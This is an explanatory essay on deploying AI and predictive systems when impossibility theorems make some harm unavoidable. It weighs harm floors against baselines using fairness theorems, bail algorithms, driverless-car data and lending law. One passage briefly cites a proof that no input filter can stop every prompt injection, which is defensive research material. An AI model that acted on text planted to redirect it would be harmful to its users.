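# Deciding whether to deploy an AI system when some harm provably cannot be removed

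## What an impossibility result tells someone deciding whether to deploy

An impossibility result is a proof that no procedure in a stated class can meet all of a stated set of requirements at once. Researchers have proved many such results about tasks that organisations now give to AI systems, such as scoring how likely a defendant is to reoffend or screening text for hidden attacks. An organisation can therefore know, before anyone builds its system, that the system will fail to meet at least one requirement, however good the engineering is. People who accept the same theorem still disagree about how it should affect the decision to deploy.

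Four families of theorem matter most for this decision:

- In fairness, a risk score is calibrated if, of the people to whom it gives a probability of p, a share p turn out to have the predicted outcome; when the outcome is more common in one group than in another, no imperfect score can be calibrated for both groups and also make its errors at equal rates in both.
- Social choice is the study of how groups decide, and there Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of merging individual rankings of three or more options into one group ranking meets a short list of reasonable-looking conditions.
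- On calibration in language models, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved that a model whose probabilities match its training text well will state some falsehoods about facts that follow no pattern.
- Adversarial robustness concerns people who choose inputs on purpose to make a system fail, and Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, proved that one kind of input filter cannot stop every prompt injection (text that an attacker plants in material an AI system reads, so that it acts against its user's wishes).

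### What a proof consists of

Lynch (1989), in *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing*, counted more than a hundred impossibility proofs about computers that work together, and her account of an early one shows the parts of such a proof. In 1976 Armin Cremers and Tom Hibbard were studying two programs that share a resource which only one of them may use at a time. Earlier papers had each offered an algorithm for a slightly different version of the problem, which didn't require defining the problem exactly, but Cremers and Hibbard had to define it to prove a limit. They wrote down the requirements: the programs never hold the resource together, work keeps moving, and neither program waits unfairly. Separately, they wrote down the class of allowable procedures, here programs that communicate through a single shared variable. They also needed assumptions about everything outside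 the procedure, such as that a program which takes the resource eventually gives it back. They could then prove that a variable with two possible values is not enough to meet all the requirements, although it is enough without the fairness requirement.

If any of these parts does not match a real system, the theorem does not apply to it. Pérez-Acle (2026) proved in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* that no finite set of machine-checkable rules can clear every safe program an AI agent might write without letting an unsafe one through. The proof assumes that a program may run forever. With a time limit, every program can be checked, though a checker that is never wrong must sometimes use nearly the whole limit to reach its answer. So before weighing the ethics, someone deciding whether to deploy needs to check whether the job requires everything the theorem lists, whether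 the planned system is in the class it covers, and whether its assumptions hold where the system will work.

### The harm floor

The useful quantity for a deployment decision is the harm floor, the least harm that any procedure in the class can cause on the task as defined. A proof that some requirement must fail puts the floor above zero if failing the requirement harms somebody, which the proof does not establish. The proof seldom shows how high the floor is. Pérez-Acle states explicitly that the theorems describe the worst case and give no probability of harm.

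A harm that cannot be eliminated can still be very small. The fairness theorem rules out exact equality, but Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, tested whether near-equality is achievable. They added a tolerable gap for each measure to the theorem's equation, then looked for models within those gaps on five real datasets. With a small margin, they found many models that satisfied three conflicting conditions at once, even where the outcome was moderately more common in one group. How reassuring this is depends on the margin. Bell and colleagues suggest that a gap between groups of 2%, 5% or even 10% in false positives may be satisfactory, but in a large group 10% is a lot of people. They also note that, under an approximate version of the original theorem, near-equality on every measure requires either near-perfect prediction or groups in which the outcome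 is almost equally common. Near-equality should therefore be harder to achieve as the difference in how common the outcome is grows.

Researchers can sometimes calculate how much conflict must remain. Hsu, Nandy and colleagues (2022), in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, built an optimisation method that adjusts a model's outputs and can certify that the result is the best available compromise between competing fairness criteria. Kalai and colleagues have a rarer kind of result, a theorem that gives a minimum error rate. If 20% of the birthdays in a training text appear there exactly once, a model that has just been trained on that text should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A decision-maker could use that minimum, but it applies to models at a stage of training that few users encounter.

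### Four claims that sound alike

People use "impossible" to mean quite different things. In the widest sense, which applies to the fairness theorem, it means that no decision-maker of any kind can do it. Manish Raghavan, one of the three researchers who proved a version of the theorem, writes in *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* that no decision-maker, "algorithmic or otherwise", can escape it, because the difficulty lies in predicting risk at all.

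Some impossibility results are narrower and apply only to systems of a certain design. The 20% in Kalai and colleagues' example concerns base models, which have been through only the first stage of training, where they learn to imitate a body of text. Other systems can escape this limit, and the paper points out that a model that always answers "I don't know" never states a falsehood. Some readers have missed this. Illinois Tech's *Hallucinations are inherent to AI*, a university library guide, states that hallucinations are inevitable and lists the paper as its first reference. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up* drew much the same conclusion for general readers. Yet OpenAI, where most of the research was done, lists the inevitability of hallucinations as a misconception in its summary, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), because a model can decline to answer.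 The mistake is easy to make because OpenAI also writes that accuracy will never reach 100%, since some questions have no answer that anyone could find.

Many impossibility theorems amount to the claim that no system can remove a harm without giving up usefulness. For example, Bhatt and colleagues show that no prompt filter can make every output safe while also passing safe prompts through unchanged and treating similar prompts similarly. A filter that replaced every prompt with the same harmless one would be perfectly safe, but useless. Their result does not cover safety training, output filters or human review. An organisation facing a theorem of this kind still has a choice, because it may decide to give up usefulness.

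Some problems remain unsolved even though no theorem rules out a solution. Lynch reports that her hunches about which way a problem would turn out were wrong about half the time. She and her colleagues once tried to prove that n programs sharing one variable need at least n values to take turns fairly, but found an algorithm that needs only about n/2. Waiting for better technology is sensible in such cases. When a proof covers every decision-maker, waiting may reduce the harm towards the minimum the proof allows, but will never eliminate it.

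Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, instead sort the theorems by mechanism into five categories: deduction (limits on what anyone can prove), indistinguishability (different causes that leave the same data), induction (too many theories that fit finite evidence), tradeoffs, and intractability (too little time or memory). Arrow's theorem and the fairness theorem are both tradeoffs. The survey's main table also marks which entries have proofs. It lists the supposed impossibility of explaining an AI system's decisions as unproved, and the "uncontrollability" of AI, Yampolskiy's own thesis, as proved only loosely and under degenerate conditions. On safety, they conclude that the limits of deduction rule out a 100% guarantee, but that probabilistic guarantees remain attainable. They then ask how much of a guarantee is enough, which no theorem in their table answers.

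### What to compare the floor with

An organisation that faces a harm floor can deploy the system as planned, or restrict its scope by using it for fewer people, inputs, actions or purposes than first intended. It can also deploy a system that abstains, declining to answer or act on some cases, or one that defers, passing those cases to another decision-maker, usually a person. Or it can decide not to use the system for the task at all.

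*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis with sixteen formal results about AI, treats every impossibility result as an engineering specification. It concedes that this principle would be weaker if the only lesson of some results were to avoid the problem entirely. That lesson is hard to draw from a proof alone, because avoiding a problem also has consequences. To account for them, an organisation can compare the harm floor with three things: the baseline, which is what happens if it does not deploy (people do the task, an older tool does it, or nobody does); the benefit of doing the task at all; and a fixed limit on harm.

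Safety engineers have long used versions of these tests. *Safetronic 2025*, a preview of a vehicle safety conference from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, starts from the point that perfect safety is typically not achievable and names several rival tests of what is acceptable. "Positive risk balance" is a comparison with the baseline, since it requires an automated car to do less harm than human drivers. "Minimum endogenous mortality" is closer to a fixed limit, since it caps the risk that a machine may add to the ordinary death rate.

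Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), combines several tests because it finds that each works well alone in many circumstances but none does in all of them. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* begins with limits on individual risk, above which a risk is unacceptable whatever the benefits. It suggests a yearly chance of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers, and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public on whom others impose the risk. HSE calls these figures guidelines, and objects that limits used alone tend to rest on worst cases and overstate the danger. Weighing costs against benefits, if used alone, puts no upper bound on what one person may have to bear. HSE also considers requiring only state-of-the-art precautions, but objects that a furniture maker would then have to keep a workshop as clean as a medicine factory. When some harm cannot be removed,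 this last test is also weak because the best possible system passes it automatically, however great that harm is.

### A worked example

Suppose an office handles 10,000 cases a year, and its present process wrongly harms 300 people. The best possible system would wrongly harm 200. If the office dropped the task, it would harm nobody, but everyone would lose what the task provides. A rule allows at most 50 wrongful harms a year.

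Against the baseline the system wins. It harms 200 people where the present process harms 300, so deployment spares 100 people a year.

Whether the benefit of the task outweighs the harm depends on how bad the harm is. If each correctly handled case counts as a gain of 1 unit and each wrongful harm as a loss of h units, the system yields 9,800 − 200h, the present process yields 9,700 − 300h, and dropping the task yields 0.

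| Loss per wrongful harm (h) | Best possible system | Present process | Task dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5,800 | 3,700 | 0 |
| 40 | 1,800 | −2,300 | 0 |
| 100 | −10,200 | −20,300 | 0 |

The system breaks even at h = 49 and the present process at a little over 32. If the harm is a late payment, and h is perhaps 20, the office should deploy the system. If h is 40, the task is worth doing with the system but not with the present process. If the harm is more like losing a home, and h is 100, the office should stop doing the task altogether, even though the system is still a clear improvement on the present process.

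The system would harm 200 people, which is over the limit of 50, and if 200 really is the floor, further engineering can't bring it under. The present process exceeds the limit by more. If the rule covers both, the office would have to stop doing the task. If it covers only software, the office would be left with a process that harms 300 people, 100 more than the system would. The office might also comply by giving the system only 2,500 cases, which would harm 50 people if errors fall evenly across cases, but somebody would still have to decide what happens to the other 7,500.

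The impossibility theorem shows only that the system's figure in this arithmetic cannot be 0. The 200 and the 300 have to be measured or estimated, h is a judgement about how much a harm matters, and somebody chose the 50. People who agree on the theorem can therefore deploy the system, refuse it or give up the task without making a mathematical mistake.

The system a supplier actually sells might also harm more people than the floor of 200. If it harms 320 a year, it is worse than the present process, even though the floor is well below the present process's figure. A low floor is therefore no evidence that a particular product is good enough, and the office would have to test the product to find out. But if the floor is above the baseline or the limit, every system in the class fails that comparison, and the office can know this without testing any of them.

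## The case for deploying the best system that is possible

One response to an impossibility result is to build the best system the result allows, and then use it. Set out as numbered steps, the argument for doing so runs:

1. It is wrong to blame anyone for failing to do the impossible.
2. The fair comparison for a system is therefore the real baseline, and not a harmless system that nobody can build.
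3. A system at the harm floor does less harm than that baseline.
4. An organisation that withholds such a system therefore causes harm it could have avoided.

The argument starts from the ethical principle that "ought implies can", usually credited to Immanuel Kant, which holds that people have a duty to do something only if they are able to do it. The principle gives organisations only a limited excuse, because many impossibility results show that several requirements conflict, and an organisation can often meet any one of them by giving up another. For example, a lender whose credit score can't be both calibrated and equal in its error rates can still have either, so people may reasonably ask why it gave up the one it did. The principle also doesn't excuse the decision to do the task at all. An engineer who can't make a bridge safe on soft ground would still be to blame for building it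 there. Defenders of deployment therefore have to rely mainly on the comparison with the baseline.

If a theorem covers every decision-maker, including people, the minimum harm it establishes is by definition no higher than the harm people do now. That doesn't follow if the theorem covers only one software design. In both cases, someone still has to measure how a real product compares with people.

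### Fairness criteria as design rules

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) makes a consequentialist version of the argument, judging a decision rule by its effects on people. It argues against using statistical fairness criteria as design rules, because a decision rule that meets the criteria can leave people in every group worse off.

The main example is screening for diabetes. Suppose a patient has probability r of having the disease, the test places a burden c on the patient in money, time and discomfort, and early treatment brings a benefit b. The test is worth having when r × b is greater than c, which means r must be greater than c/b. If b is 50 times c, doctors should test everyone whose risk is above 2%.

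The researchers applied a 1.5% threshold, which other researchers had recommended, to survey data on about 15,000 American adults. Diabetes is more common among Asian Americans (11%) than among White Americans (9%), and the single threshold would send 81% of Asian Americans for screening but only 69% of White Americans. Among people who don't have diabetes, it selects 79% of Asian Americans and 67% of White Americans, so the false positive rates are also unequal.

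A hospital could screen 75% of each group by raising the risk threshold to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lowering it to 1% for White Americans. But this would make nobody better off, because Asian Americans with a risk between 1.5% and 2.2% would miss a test that was worth having, and White Americans with a risk between 1% and 1.5% would take one that wasn't.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that, for almost every way risk can be distributed within groups, the rule that is best for patients gives the groups different screening rates and different false positive rates. This happens because these rates count everyone above the threshold, including people far above it, so they depend on how risk is distributed in a group as well as on the standard that doctors apply.

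Hiding group membership from the model doesn't solve the problem either. When race is left out, the nominal 1.5% threshold works like a 1% threshold for White patients and a 3% threshold for Asian patients. Similarly, in Broward County, Florida, women with a score of seven on COMPAS, a widely used criminal justice risk tool, reoffend about 55% of the time, while men with the same score reoffend about 65% of the time.

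This is a good argument against equalising error rates automatically, but diabetes screening is an unusually easy case. The patient who bears the burden of the test also benefits from it, and a hospital can in principle test everyone. A judge who jails a defendant harms that person to protect other people, so the best rule for the public is no longer the best rule for each individual. The paper treats cases with competing interests separately, and says designers have to confront the trade-offs in them directly.

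### Judges and bail

Some of the best-known evidence that an algorithm can beat the existing decision-makers also comes from bail decisions. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, based largely on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. For *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained an algorithm to make this prediction from the records of about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013.

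If the algorithm would release someone whom the judge jailed, there is no outcome to check, because nobody knows what that defendant would have done if released. The researchers couldn't assume that jailed defendants resembled released ones with similar records, because a judge may notice things in court that aren't in the file.

They got around this by using two facts: some judges are more lenient than others, and cases are assigned to judges more or less at random. Lenient judges release many people, and the outcomes for those people are known. From this pool, the researchers had the algorithm select the riskiest people to jail until its jailing rate matched that of the stricter judges. They could then compare the algorithm's outcomes with those of the stricter judges. The jailing rates had to match because any system can reduce crime by jailing more people.

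Evaluating a policy for every defendant still required estimating how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. In that simulation, the algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in jailing, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. The main outcome counted as "crime" was failing to appear in court. Violent crime fell too, and the algorithm could achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities.

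Other work supports the view that human judgment is a poor baseline. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) repeated an experiment in which untrained people had predicted reoffending as well as an algorithm did. It found the same result under similar conditions, but the algorithms predicted better than people on three other datasets. The gap was especially large when people didn't learn straight away whether each prediction was right, which is closer to a judge's situation. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan, who co-wrote the bail study, adds that different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and that a single judge varies from day to day.

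The simulated gains depend on somebody following the algorithm, however, and courts generally give risk scores to judges as advice. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes an experiment in which judges read invented cases, some with a risk estimate attached. The estimate lowered the probability of incarceration for affluent defendants from 59.5% to 44.4%, but raised it for relatively poor ones from 45.8% to 61.2%. These were not real sentences, but they are a reason to compare the baseline with the algorithm and its users together, since an accurate score may do more harm than expected once people interpret it.

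### Driverless cars

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several American cities, is a simpler current example of the baseline argument. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. That is 82% below its benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers on comparable roads. Its rate of crashes causing serious injury or death is 95% below the human benchmark. At these rates, Waymo's cars were in about 180 injury crashes, regardless of fault, while human drivers would have been in about 1,020 over the same distance.

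Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, and it increases the human figure to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would fall to roughly 75%, which is still large.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an independent research group, reached a similar conclusion using a different method. It removed the minor Waymo crashes that an ordinary driver wouldn't have reported and left the human figures unadjusted. The cars had 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Smart Cities Dive, a trade publication, gives the overall rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower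 than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), makes the baseline argument in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often than human drivers*, complaining that people have expected driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Streetsblog USA (2026), in a headline about the same study, called the human standard far too low. That objection has some force, because the human average includes people who drive drunk or half asleep. A city might also make its human drivers safer by other means, but until it does, Waymo's passengers and other road users would face the current human drivers if Waymo's cars were not deployed.

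Nobody has proved that driverless cars must injure people, and better engineering may reduce the 180 crashes further. The case for deploying them is just as strong without such a proof, which suggests that the general argument also rests mostly on the comparison with the baseline. An impossibility theorem adds a reason not to wait for a harmless system.

### Best by whose measure?

A system can only be the best possible at achieving some objective, and somebody has to choose that objective. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, describe how designers list the available options, define a quantity to maximise and set the constraints before any optimisation begins. In their view, optimisation "does not necessarily imbue a decision with legitimacy or ethical justification". The list of options is particularly important when the question is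 whether to deploy at all, because stopping the task can't be the optimal answer unless somebody has included it as an option.

What a model predicts may also be a poor stand-in for what people care about. In an earlier version of their paper, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) point out that police arrest Black and White people at different rates for the same offences, especially minor ones such as drug use. A model that predicts arrests very well can therefore overstate how likely Black defendants are to commit crimes. Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest predicting violent offences instead, because they think arrest records for those offences are less distorted.

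Cofone (2025) goes further in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, arguing that there is no general trade-off between fairness and accuracy. An employer can't directly record who will be a good employee, so its model might instead predict how closely applicants resemble current staff. Correcting that model for fairness could make it better at finding good employees, even if it becomes worse at predicting resemblance. Cofone is right that a reported loss of accuracy may not be a real loss, but the conditions of the fairness theorem can hold for any outcome the designers choose to predict, including a better one.

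Even with agreed objectives, there may be no single best system. The bail algorithm could deliver less crime with the same number of people in jail, fewer people in jail with the same amount of crime, or something in between. These options lie along a trade-off curve, where improving one outcome worsens the other. Mathematics can rule out policies that do worse on both counts, but it can't determine which point on the curve is best. The college admissions example in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* has the same structure. The paper proves that common fairness criteria almost always produce a class that is both less diverse and less academically prepared than it could have been. That is a reason to reject those criteria, but a college must still decide how much diversity to trade for how much preparation.

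Defenders can reply that all of this also applies to the existing process. Judges weigh crime against jailing too, but each does it differently and few write down the weights. Corbett-Davies and colleagues want organisations to treat algorithms as policy choices and design them accordingly, and other people can at least read and dispute a written objective. I think this answers anyone who wants to keep the existing process because the algorithm contains value judgements. It doesn't entitle a supplier to make those judgements for everybody else, which depends on who may accept the remaining risk.

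### Showing that a system is at the floor

An organisation that defends its system as the best possible also needs evidence that nothing better was available. This evidence is hard to get because many different models can be equally accurate on the same task, which is known as model multiplicity. Suppose 500 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and all of them would repay it. One model wrongly rejects 30 people from the first group and 70 from the second. Another wrongly rejects 48 and 52. Both make 100 mistakes, but the gap between the groups' rejection rates is 8 percentage points with the first model and less than 1 with the second. Even if some disparity is provably unavoidable, a lender using the first model can't use that to justify an 8-point gap.

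Emily Black and colleagues argued in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that companies in areas such as lending, housing and hiring should have a legal duty to search for equally good models with smaller disparities before deployment, since such models often exist.

Such a search has limits. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) show in *Fundamental Limits in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that a less discriminatory model almost always exists in hindsight for a fixed set of people, but may not do as well on new people. The size of each group and its base rate (the share of the group with the predicted outcome) also limit which combinations of accuracy and disparity are possible. Finding a model with less disparity at a given level of usefulness is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. A less discriminatory model that serves the business equally well may also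 leave consumers worse off, including those in the disadvantaged group.

The same paper reports that search methods requiring little computation still work well in practice. A company therefore can't use the worst case as an excuse not to search, but it would be unreasonable to demand proof that it found the best model. A more realistic standard is a record of what it tried, with results from tests on people whose data wasn't used in the search.

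Defenders of deployment can accept this and still object to waiting. In the earlier office example, the new system spared 100 people a year, so delaying it for six months to look for a better one would mean about 50 more people harmed. If the search then reduced the system's yearly harms from 200 to 180, the office would need two and a half years to make up for the delay. It could avoid the extra harm by deploying the first system and replacing it later. This is a good reply when tests have already shown that the first system beats the baseline, but the office has to keep searching after deployment, when it has less incentive to do so.

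### Whether American law requires the search

In the United States, much of the legal pressure to search has come from disparate-impact law, which can make a practice illegal because of its effects even if nobody intended to discriminate. The Supreme Court established the doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971. Duke Power had required a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded many Black employees and had little to do with how well people did the job. The law forbids only unjustified disparities. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains that a lender could defend a practice that served a legitimate business need, unless a less discriminatory alternative could reasonably meet the same need.

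The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the federal credit rules, removed that test on April 22, 2026 and stated that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't recognise disparate-impact liability, according to its *12 CFR Part 1002*. The law firm Husch Blackwell notes that the bureau had never taken this position in the nearly 50 years since the act, and says the change took effect on July 21, 2026. Lenders remain liable for intentional discrimination, including the use of neutral-looking criteria as proxies for characteristics such as race. The change covers credit only; disparate-impact claims in employment and housing rest on other statutes.

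Opponents are fighting the rule in court. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association sued on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*), in what Law360 describes as the second such case (*CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*). Fourteen state attorneys general announced in September that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending and other areas (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). New Jersey has its own disparate-impact rule, which the Mortgage Bankers Association is asking a federal court to strike down, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law prohibits (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

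A lender can therefore comply with the federal credit rule without looking for a less discriminatory model, though it may still face a claim under state law. Where no law requires lenders to look, outsiders may have no evidence beyond the lender's own claim that its system is the best possible.

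## The case for not deploying

The case for deployment rests mainly on comparing the system with the baseline. People can accept that comparison and still oppose deployment for several reasons: nobody should be doing the task, the deployer hasn't proved its case, a harm can be unavoidable and still unacceptable, or the harm is of a kind subject to a fixed limit. An impossibility result affects each reason differently, and some hardly at all.

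### When the task itself is wrong

The argument against using prediction in criminal justice is older than the fairness theorem. The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt argued in *Against Prediction* (2006) for a presumption against using statistical prediction in policing and punishment. He proposed more randomisation instead.

Harcourt's first objection is that profiling can increase crime. Suppose 1,000 people belong to a group in which 10% carry drugs, and 9,000 belong to a group in which 2% do. Police move their searches to the first group, and its rate falls to 9%, so there are 10 fewer carriers. But if people in the second group notice that police have stopped searching them, and their rate rises to 2.5%, there are 45 more. His second objection is that profiles reinforce themselves. Police who search one group more often catch more of its offenders, treat those catches as evidence about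 who offends, and search that group even more. His third is that prediction changes what people think punishment is for. Sentences come to depend on what a person might do later, because a criminal record is easier to measure than what someone deserves.

Barnes (2008), in *Against Judgment*, replies that the first two objections describe bad uses of prediction. Police could aim to reduce total crime instead of maximising the share of searches that find something, and they could allow for the bias in their data. The third objection is harder to answer with better statistics. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, asks readers to imagine that journalists had found no racial disparity in COMPAS. It would still be debatable whether a state may jail people to prevent crimes they haven't committed. Narayanan takes no side in that debate, but his example shows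 that it depends little on the fairness theorem. Harcourt's third objection would apply even to a perfect predictor, which the theorem doesn't cover.

A theorem is more useful to critics than a flaw in one risk tool, which the supplier can offer to fix. The fairness theorem covers every way of giving risk scores to individuals, so no supplier can offer a version that avoids the conflict. In *Roles for Computing in Social Change*, Abebe, Barocas and colleagues (2019) call this use of technical results "rebuttal" and hope that it may lead people to consider broader changes. Most of their examples rest on expert judgement rather than proof. For instance, computing researchers told US immigration officials that no computational method could reliably predict whether a visa applicant would become a "positively contributing member of society", and the government later dropped the plan.

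Abebe and colleagues also warn that rebuttal can go wrong in two ways. Saying that a tool doesn't work invites people to improve it, even if the real objection is to what it does. They cite the sociologist Kevin Haggerty, who wondered whether critics who called surveillance cameras ineffective would have been happy with effective ones. Rebuttal can also lead policymakers to give up on useful tools. For example, the fact that no filter can catch all hate speech without mistakes doesn't mean social media platforms shouldn't filter it.

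The main reply to Harcourt is that a sound argument against predicting who is dangerous applies equally when people make the predictions. Sapir (2008), in *Against Prevention?*, points out that a psychiatrist who calls a prisoner dangerous because the prisoner has a certain disorder, or won't admit guilt, is also relying on how similar people tend to behave. Harcourt agrees, and had already written in his book that "we should not return to the clinical", meaning prediction by expert judgement.

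If Harcourt is right, courts should stop punishing people for predicted crimes. His objection would still apply if judges made these predictions without the software, and the New York bail study suggests that their predictions might be worse. The objection may also apply to only some uses of prediction. Castro et al. argue that none of the theories of punishment they consider justifies a longer sentence for a likely reoffender, but they accept that predictions can help officials decide whom to supervise when supervisors are scarce.

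### Who has to prove what

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) argues that developers and deployers should have to justify their systems in advance. At present, civil society groups have to show that each system is harmful. The paper doesn't argue that every use of prediction is wrong. Its argument applies to any system that uses machine learning to predict an individual's future and then makes decisions about that person based on the prediction. This includes COMPAS but not software that decides which streets police should patrol, because those decisions aren't about individuals.

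They make seven objections, which they think a developer can't engineer away:

| Objection | Example |
|---|---|
| Good predictions may not lead to good decisions | Setting higher bail because of predicted reoffending can itself make reoffending more likely |
| The outcome predicted is a poor stand-in for what matters | A health tool predicted patients' costs to find those with the greatest needs, but people with poor access to care may cost less |
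| The training data doesn't match the place of use | In some courts that use one bail tool, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the tool's training data, which leads to too much detention |
| Individual lives are hard to predict | The developer of a sepsis tool reported accuracy of 0.76 to 0.83, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5; a later study found 0.63 |
| Performance differs between groups, and no algorithm can fix this | The fairness theorem |
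| People can't effectively contest decisions | Defendants can't correct errors in the criminal records that COMPAS uses |
| People adapt to the measure | A proposed score for allocating kidneys would have favoured patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age |

To test whether these problems recur, the researchers went through 387 news reports, papers and web pages and found 47 possible examples of such systems. They chose eight that were in use, well documented, widespread and important in people's lives. They then checked each system against each objection and found some evidence for the objection in all 56 combinations.

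That evidence is concrete in 22 of the combinations and partial or circumstantial in the other 34. Two much-studied tools, COMPAS and a child-protection tool used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, account for 12 of the 22, while a life insurance tool called Velogica has no concrete evidence against it. Wang and colleagues attribute the gaps to secretive developers and a shortage of research, which is plausible and supports their case for making developers disclose more. But the gaps also mean that they have established the full set of objections much better for two tools than for the other six.

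Only one of the seven objections uses an impossibility result. Wang and colleagues interpret the fairness theorem as a formal version of the familiar point that a system will be unjust if it accounts only for current differences between people and not for the prejudice that helped cause them. The theorem itself contains nothing about prejudice or injustice. Whether the unequal errors are unjust depends partly on the historical reasons why the base rates differ.

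The researchers conclude from the seven objections together that such systems are "presumptively illegitimate". The public has accepted these systems because developers promised accuracy, fairness and efficiency, so a system that can't deliver them has lost its justification. The researchers provide 27 questions, between two and five for each objection, that a developer should answer before deployment. The standard rises with the stakes, so it is low for a travel agency that predicts who might want a holiday and high for a government that imposes a serious burden on people who can't go elsewhere.

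Hiring software illustrates why the burden of proof might belong with the developer. Narayanan reports that suppliers advertise audits for racial and gender bias but, as far as he knows, have never let outsiders test whether their products predict who will do a job well. When journalists tested one video-interview tool, it gave the same candidate a much higher score after they digitally added a bookshelf to the background. Suppliers have little reason to allow outside tests of predictive accuracy if they can sell their products without them.

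Defenders of deployment reply that a default against new systems protects the present process, whatever its faults. Wang and colleagues describe human judgement as noisy, costly, biased and arbitrary. Whether the default reduces harm depends on which systems it keeps out. In the earlier office example, the present process wrongly harms 300 people a year, the best system would harm 200 and a poor product 320. Suppose the office needs a year to find out which it would be getting. Waiting would harm 100 more people if the product is good, but 20 fewer if it is poor. Deploying at once would harm fewer people on average if the chance of a good product is more than one in six. If a poor product would harm 600 people, that chance must be more than three in four. A burden of proof is therefore most valuable where a bad product could do much more damage than the present process.

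Wang and colleagues concede that a system may be legitimate if every alternative, including ending the decision-making system altogether, either fails to fix its shortcomings or causes other serious harm. How well the current process works therefore still matters, but it isn't the only alternative to the new software. They also suggest partial lotteries, in which a college or research funder chooses at random among applicants who meet a minimum standard, and simple published categories of the kind many governments used for Covid vaccines. Judges and hiring managers also predict badly and can be hard to challenge, so an even-handed rule would apply the same questions to the existing process. It would still be reasonable to ask the deployer to gather the evidence, since the deployer and its supplier control most of the data.

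### Unavoidable harm can still be unacceptable

The fact that a risk can't be removed doesn't make it acceptable. *Acceptable Misalignment* (Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about robots that go on learning after release. It argues that nobody can fully align these robots with human values, because people disagree about who should choose the values and which to include, values change over time, and engineers may be unable to encode them with all their exceptions. This is a philosophical argument and not a mathematical proof, but the paper's main point would apply equally to a proved limit.

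Van Lier and colleagues compare the problem to building a playground, where designers can't stop children falling but can limit the height of the fall and soften the ground. They set three conditions for accepting residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all such precautions.

The risk must be limited, meaning that the harm has credible bounds. Its likelihood and severity matter, as do the number and vulnerability of the people exposed, whether the effects are reversible, and whether many small risks could add up to a serious one. The risk must also be justified. A small risk can be unfair if it all falls on workers or vulnerable users, and people may put up with a technology without having the information or alternatives to refuse it. Finally, the judgement must be open to revision. For example, children have burned themselves on playground equipment as summers get hotter, so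 an inspector may need to reconsider equipment that once seemed safe.

These conditions are stricter than requiring the best possible system, but they don't amount to a general case against deployment. Van Lier and colleagues list non-deployment as one response to a risk that developers can't credibly limit, alongside more testing, stronger safeguards and narrower operating conditions.

Refusing to deploy can also harm people, and the three conditions don't directly cover that harm. Van Lier and colleagues accept that robots could give people more independence and access to help that is otherwise hard to get. If a city bans such robots, some of the harm falls on people who can't get out of bed unaided. The city could apply the same conditions to its ban by asking how much harm the ban might cause, who would suffer it, and whether the city could reverse it. A ban is usually easy to lift later,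 which is an advantage when nobody knows how dangerous the robots are, but lifting it won't help anyone who has already died for lack of care.

### Harms with a fixed limit

Revising a risk assessment can't help anyone the system has already killed, so Van Lier and colleagues hold that a low probability doesn't make a catastrophic or irreversible harm acceptable, whereas a fairly frequent failure may be tolerable if people can easily repair the damage. Taken literally, the first claim would rule out cars, because any car might kill someone. A usable limit must therefore specify a probability as well as a type of harm, as HSE's guidelines do for the yearly chance of death.

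There is still good reason to set stricter limits on irreversible harms than on repairable ones. An organisation that wrongly delays a payment can correct the mistake, compensate the person and use what it learned to improve the system. A catastrophe may leave nobody able to do these things. But this reasoning supports caution about deployment only when deployment is the riskier option. A hospital that refuses a diagnostic system because it might miss a fatal illness has to consider how many fatal illnesses its doctors miss.

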